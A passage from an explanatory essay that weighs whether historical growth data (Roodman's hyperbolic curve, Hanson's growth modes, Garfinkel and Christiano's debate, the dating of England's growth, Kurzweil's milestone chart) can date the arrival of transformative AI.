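The timing fits the claim about births. Birth rates fell, population growth peaked in the 1960s, and growth in world product later fell short of Roodman's curve. But ideas may have become harder to find over the same period, as the rising cost of improving computer chips suggests. If that contributed to the slowdown, restoring the supply of researchers would reverse only part of it. In Roodman's models, however, output can still explode when ideas keep getting harder to find, provided investment in research grows fast enough.

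The curve provides no evidence that AI can replace people, because it covers no period when machines did most of the research. That premise has to rest on measurements of AI systems, such as the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic. METR concluded that people there still make the most important contributions, so the loop is at most partly closed. The curve also doesn't support the claim that nothing else will limit growth. Jones and Tonetti's weak links or an energy shortage could do so even if AI workers were plentiful.

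However, replacing people with AI would remove one limit on growth. A human population can't double in a year, and a new researcher takes decades to raise and train. Copying a program takes minutes, though somebody still has to build the computers it runs on. Yakovenko attributes the end of accelerating population growth to the human lifespan, which wouldn't limit AI workers.

The restored-loop argument is incompatible with Roodman's date. His curve, which runs from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and reaches infinity in 2047, assumes that the same feedback operated throughout. If the loop broke in 1880 or the 1960s, the acceleration toward infinity stopped then and can resume only when AI closes the loop.

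Suppose AI closes the loop in 2030, when world product is doubling every 19 years, as it did from 2000 to 2019, and that growth then responds to the size of the economy as strongly as it does on Roodman's curve. Output would reach infinity in about 2079, and annual growth would pass 30 percent about seven years before that. A faster loop would make both dates earlier, and closing the loop ten years later would delay both by ten years. The explosion can't be dated from the historical curve, because the curve doesn't show when AI will be able to replace researchers.

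## Whether past turning points can be dated at all

Hanson's growth modes and Roodman's curve both use the history of economic growth to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. To do this, a forecaster needs to know how fast the world economy grew thousands of years ago, when growth sped up, and whether AI is comparable to the causes of those earlier accelerations. Critics doubt that anyone knows these things well enough.

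### Guesses built on guesses

In *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, Newberry (2023) compared six sets of world population estimates and found that all of them rest on educated guesswork. Archaeology can support estimates for particular regions and times, but the record is too patchy to cover the whole world over thousands of years. Many later researchers took figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy and Jones joked that they had occasionally "pulled figures out of the sky", and they based their estimate for the time before 10,000 BC partly on how densely gorillas live today.

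The estimates aren't independent either. McEvedy and Jones relied heavily on figures from decades earlier. Kremer used theirs in his study of population and technology, DeLong used Kremer's to estimate world product, and Hanson used DeLong's. If Kremer's model and Hanson's both fit the record, the second fit adds little evidence, because most of the early numbers are the same.

Newberry still finds two broad shifts in the best of the six sets. Population was roughly level until about 10,000 BC, rose slowly until about 1700 AD, and then rose sharply. Archaeologists have separate evidence for the first shift, including signs that birth rates jumped when people took up farming. But to extrapolate the pattern, a forecaster also needs to know what happened between the two shifts, and the evidence for that period is much worse.

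### Looking for steady acceleration

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, asked whether growth accelerated all the way from the first farms to the twentieth century, as Kremer's and Roodman's models imply. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC, about four-fifths of the time since farming began, all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

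Garfinkel then fitted Kremer's kind of data with the equation

growth rate = a × P^b,

where P is population. As in the earlier equations, growth is exponential if b is zero and hyperbolic if b is above zero. Starting in 10,000 BC and adding one data point at a time, Garfinkel could not distinguish b from zero until about 1750. When he gave more weight to figures that cover longer periods, b came out above zero for most of the record, but mainly because of a single data point for 10,000 to 5000 BC.

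Adding the years after 1750 doesn't settle the matter. Garfinkel points out that if population had been constant until 1700 and then grown by a steady 2 percent a year, the same method would still give a value of b above zero, even though the growth rate would have changed only once.

Roodman objected that parts of Garfinkel's analysis test whether b equals 1, even though any value above zero makes the curve reach infinity on a finite date, and Garfinkel accepted the criticism. Garfinkel's range for b is about −0.2 to 0.5 for population up to 1700, while Roodman's estimate for world product since 10,000 BCE is about 0.55. The early data are therefore consistent with both plain exponential growth and considerable acceleration.

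Archaeologists also estimate past populations by counting bones, charcoal and other remains that radiocarbon dating places in each period. In most of the regional series that Garfinkel examined, the population grew in one short burst and then stayed flat or fell. Researchers often attribute the burst to the start of intensive farming. Growth averaged over the few thousand years around each burst was about as fast as growth is usually estimated to have been from 1 to 1500 CE. If that is right, growth did not keep accelerating while most people farmed.

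Paul Christiano, who debated Garfinkel in the comments, distrusted these series because people who change how they live also change what they leave behind. He also suspected that researchers had dated the start of intensive farming by when population took off, in which case the date can't be evidence that farming caused the take-off. Garfinkel didn't know how the researchers had chosen the date, and he gave about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for this question.

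### One curve or three

Christiano thinks that if the data are this poor, forecasters should prefer the simpler explanation, which he thinks is continuous acceleration with a lot of random variation. A model with three separate exponentials has more free parameters, so it would fit the record fairly closely even if it were wrong. He adds that this model fits the data after 1500 terribly, and those are the only data Garfinkel considers at all reliable.

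Garfinkel replied that he saw no reason why the change from farming to industry should look like the sum of two exponentials. World population figures rely on guesses for most countries until well after 1500. American crops such as potatoes and maize also reached Europe and Asia early in that period and raised population there, an increase that may have been a one-off rather than part of any trend.

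The population in 1 CE matters more than any other figure in this debate. The usual estimates show population growing faster between 1 and 1500 than over the previous ten thousand years, which is the main sign of acceleration within the farming era. Christiano grants that an error of 1.5 times in the 1 CE figure would affect this comparison. He finds it plausible that the figure is off by a factor of two or more, which he thinks would "totally kill any inference about growth rates".

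His arithmetic shows how much the case for acceleration depends on estimates of growth after 1 CE. Suppose population grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE. Starting from the 4 million people in Roodman's series, that would mean 52 billion people by 1 CE, so growth must have been slower before then. But if population only doubled between 1 CE and 1500, the same reasoning gives 100-fold growth before 1 CE, or 400 million people. That is far easier to believe, so the case for acceleration during those millennia mostly disappears.

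Christiano thinks this removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration without favouring separate jumps. Garfinkel leans towards separate jumps on other grounds, because most prominent economic historians seem to hold that view and because the industrial revolution was so local. Britain produced most of the key inventions, while China made little technical progress at the time despite having about 30 times as many people. This is hard to explain if growth speeds up because more people have more ideas.

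Christiano answers that a few centuries are ordinary noise in a process lasting ten thousand years, and that China would probably have industrialised fairly soon after Europe. Garfinkel also lists seven ways in which premodern economies differed from modern ones, such as relying on plants and animals for nearly all their energy. Christiano replies that seven separate causes would produce gradual change unless something made them all shift together. The economic historian Robert Allen has proposed such a cause. As Garfinkel summarises it, expanding trade raised English wages, which together with cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and the machines then kept growth going. Garfinkel finds such causal stories incomplete, and considers steady acceleration and a single jump about equally plausible.

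### A test that could fail

Roodman complained that almost nobody in this literature explains how to measure whether a curve fits. If a researcher may attribute every gap between curve and data to error, then any curve fits the history of world population. In a proper test, the researcher states in advance how the errors should behave, for example that they should be independent. An S-curve that goes flat in 1950 would fail such a test, because population kept rising and the curve would be too low in every later year.

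Kremer's was the only earlier study Roodman found that met this standard. Roodman's own model partly failed his test, since nineteenth-century growth was faster than it predicted. He accepts that growth may have sped up in episodes, but he has no equations to explain why they occur.

Explicit tests are better than judging curves by eye, but they can't make up for poor data. One of the datasets Newberry compared came from a demographer who drew a curve through published figures for each country and extended it into the past. Neighbouring errors in such a series are correlated whichever growth model is true, so this correlation is not good evidence against the model. Roodman concedes that, with such bad data, it isn't obvious that sophisticated mathematics teaches us more than informal argument.

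### Seven dates for one revolution

England has far better records than the world as a whole, but economists still disagree about when its growth began. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated the date from wages and population between 1250 and 1870. Their simplest model is

log wage = constant − 0.7 × log population + log productivity.

The sign is negative because England's land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output. The 0.7 comes from comparing the rise in wages between the 1340s and the 1360s with the fall in population from the Black Death. With productivity unchanged, halving the population raises wages by about 62 percent.

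Plagues halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. Then the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels, so productivity can hardly have grown in between. Later in the century, wages were higher than the earlier relationship between population and wages would predict. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity growth began in about 1600, two centuries before the conventional date for the industrial revolution.

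The 1600 date is uncertain. In the paper's simple model, there is a 60 percent chance that growth began before 1640 and a 27 percent chance that it began after 1680. The paper also considered only start dates between 1550 and 1800, and assumed a second change in 1810 instead of estimating it. The margin of error for the period before 1600 allows for productivity growth of 0.4 percent per decade, which would double productivity in about 1,700 years. So 1600 may be when growth became fast enough to detect rather than when it began.

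The size of the later change also depends on the model. In the simple version, growth jumps from 4 to 19 percent per decade in 1810. In the full version, which includes capital and lets land become less important as coal replaces muscle power, growth rises only from 2 to 5 percent. So 1810 is the clear turning point in the simple version, but in the full version it is hard to choose between 1600 and 1810.

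Bouscasse and colleagues list several rival dates for the start of growth. With Newberry's date for population and the two from Hanson's fits, the candidates are:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1270 or earlier | British output per person was already rising slowly |
| About 1500 | Western Europe began to pull ahead of other regions |
| About 1600 | English productivity began to grow |
| About 1750 | World population began to rise steeply |
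| About 1800 | The industrial revolution, by the conventional date |
| 1903 | Industry became the largest part of world product in Hanson's first fit |
| 2020 | Industry became the largest part in Hanson's second fit |

The proposed dates for past turning points describe different things, so better data would not reduce them to one. Anton Howes, an economic historian commenting on Garfinkel's post, explained that an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have changed total output, since most of the economy was farming. He also cited the historian Gregory Clark's example of English wages, which did not pass their medieval level until the nineteenth century when measured by what a farm labourer of the time bought, but improved steadily from about 1500 when measured by what a middle-class American buys today.

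Counting doublings partly answers this objection, because a large error in years is a small error in doublings when growth is slow. By the doubling times derived from DeLong's figures, world product doubled less than twice between 1270 and 1800. It now doubles about every 19 years, so dating a turning point to one of those years rather than the other moves a forecast by about 35 years.

The reply fails for Hanson's two dates, 1903 and 2020. World product doubled about six times between them, almost as many times as in the whole farming era, so the choice of date could move a forecast by more than a century. The two fits are almost equally close to the data, so accuracy can't decide between them. Hanson is dating when industry came to dominate, which depends on how a model divides the economy into old and new parts. The date for farming also depends on whether it marks the first change in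 growth or the point of dominance. Newberry puts the first shift in population growth at about 10,000 BC, but farming does not become the largest part of Hanson's models until about 4700 BC.

### How a list of milestones produces a date

Some forecasters use a list of past milestones, rather than growth data, to date the next turning point. Kurzweil's well-known chart runs from the origin of life to modern computing. It plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one, on logarithmic scales. The points fall near a straight line, and the gaps between milestones shrink towards zero as the line approaches the present.

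A list can produce such a line even if history never sped up. Suppose that something important has always happened once every ten years. A historian who knows more about recent times lists one event from 10 years ago, one from 100 years ago, one from 1,000 years ago, and so on:

| Years before the list | Years until the next event listed | Important events in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 |
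| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 |
| 100 | 90 | 9 |

On logarithmic scales, the first two columns make an exactly straight line. Each gap is a tenth of the one before, so extending the line from the last event gives gaps of 9 years, 0.9 years, 0.09 years and so on, which add up to 10 years. The last event happened 10 years before the historian wrote the list, so the line implies infinitely many milestones by the year of writing. A historian with the same habits writing in 1500 or 2026 would reach the same conclusion about that year.

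Combining lists from several authors doesn't solve this if all of them remember recent events better than ancient ones. Comparing lists from different centuries would be a better test. If history is accelerating towards a particular date, old and new lists should give about the same date, but if the pattern comes from memory, later lists will give later dates.

Defenders of such charts can reply that more happens now because there are more people. Newberry cites an estimate that 8 to 9 billion people lived between 190,000 and 10,000 BC, about as many as are alive today. If the number of important events is proportional to the number of lives, one modern lifetime should contain about as many as those 180,000 years. This is a fair point, but it rests on population figures, so a forecaster who accepts it might as well use those figures directly and leave out the historian's choice of milestones.

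### What two cases can support

Transformative AI belongs by definition with farming and industry in the class of inventions that transform growth, but that doesn't show that any real AI system will qualify. AI also belongs to the class of major inventions, most of which did not transform growth. Electricity and the computer, for example, apparently never changed the American growth rate.

Roodman defends using such classes, citing research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people forecast better when they also consider how similar cases turned out, even if that means ignoring what is special about their own. But he warns that many comparisons qualify. Hanson's eras and Roodman's curve are two, and colonies of bacteria could be a third. The research supports consulting comparisons but doesn't show which to trust.

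Garfinkel doubts that the earlier eras of growth are instances of the same process. He thinks human evolution may have caused most of the growth among hunter-gatherers. Farming societies grew by clearing land, spreading better crops and keeping more animals, whereas science and fossil fuels matter far more today. If growth had different causes in each era, the length of one era is poor evidence about the length of another.

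Even if the eras are comparable, two are too few to date the next transition. In Hanson's second fit, hunting lasted 8.9 doublings and farming 7.6. If era lengths follow a bell curve, an assumption in Hanson's favour, the standard 95 percent range for a third era runs from zero to about 22.5 doublings. Industry has completed about ten, so the next transition could come at any time in the next 240 years. Adding the growth of animal brains as a third case, with its 16 doublings, raises the top of the range to 33.

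Two cases are more useful for judging whether growth will speed up again at all than for predicting when. Both earlier eras ended with a jump to faster growth. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, then divides the first by the second, which gives a 3/4 chance that the present era will end the same way. Garfinkel thinks that two past jumps should imply a chance above 50 percent of at least one more. Neither estimate includes a date, and both depend heavily on what the forecaster assumed before looking at history.

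### Constant growth is not a safe default

None of these objections makes it reasonable to assume that growth will continue at its present rate. World product doubled in the 19 years to 2019. In Roodman's series, it has doubled only 15.5 times since 10,000 BCE. If each of those doublings had taken 19 years, they would have taken 295 years in total, and the world economy would have been no bigger in 1724 than it was in 10,000 BCE.

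This conclusion holds even if the data are inaccurate. If Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE were ten times too high, the date would move back only to about 1660, which is just as absurd. Growth must therefore have been far slower for most of history, whether it accelerated smoothly or in jumps, and whenever any jumps came.

In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky argues that another speed-up is plausible whether past growth accelerated smoothly or went through separate modes, though he thinks his case would be somewhat weaker if the modes were separate. His reply to people who demand extraordinary evidence for any break with steady growth therefore doesn't depend on which picture of history is right.

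But growth rates can fall as well as rise. Roodman gives significant weight to the possibility that all the great accelerations have already happened. A commenter on Garfinkel's post suggested that the number of transformative inventions may be limited and that people have already made most of them, in which case growth will eventually fall to zero. Christiano thinks the slower growth of recent decades makes further stagnation more likely. He summarizes the historical evidence for a coming acceleration as "maybe, maybe not", and looks to current technology for evidence of whether one is near.
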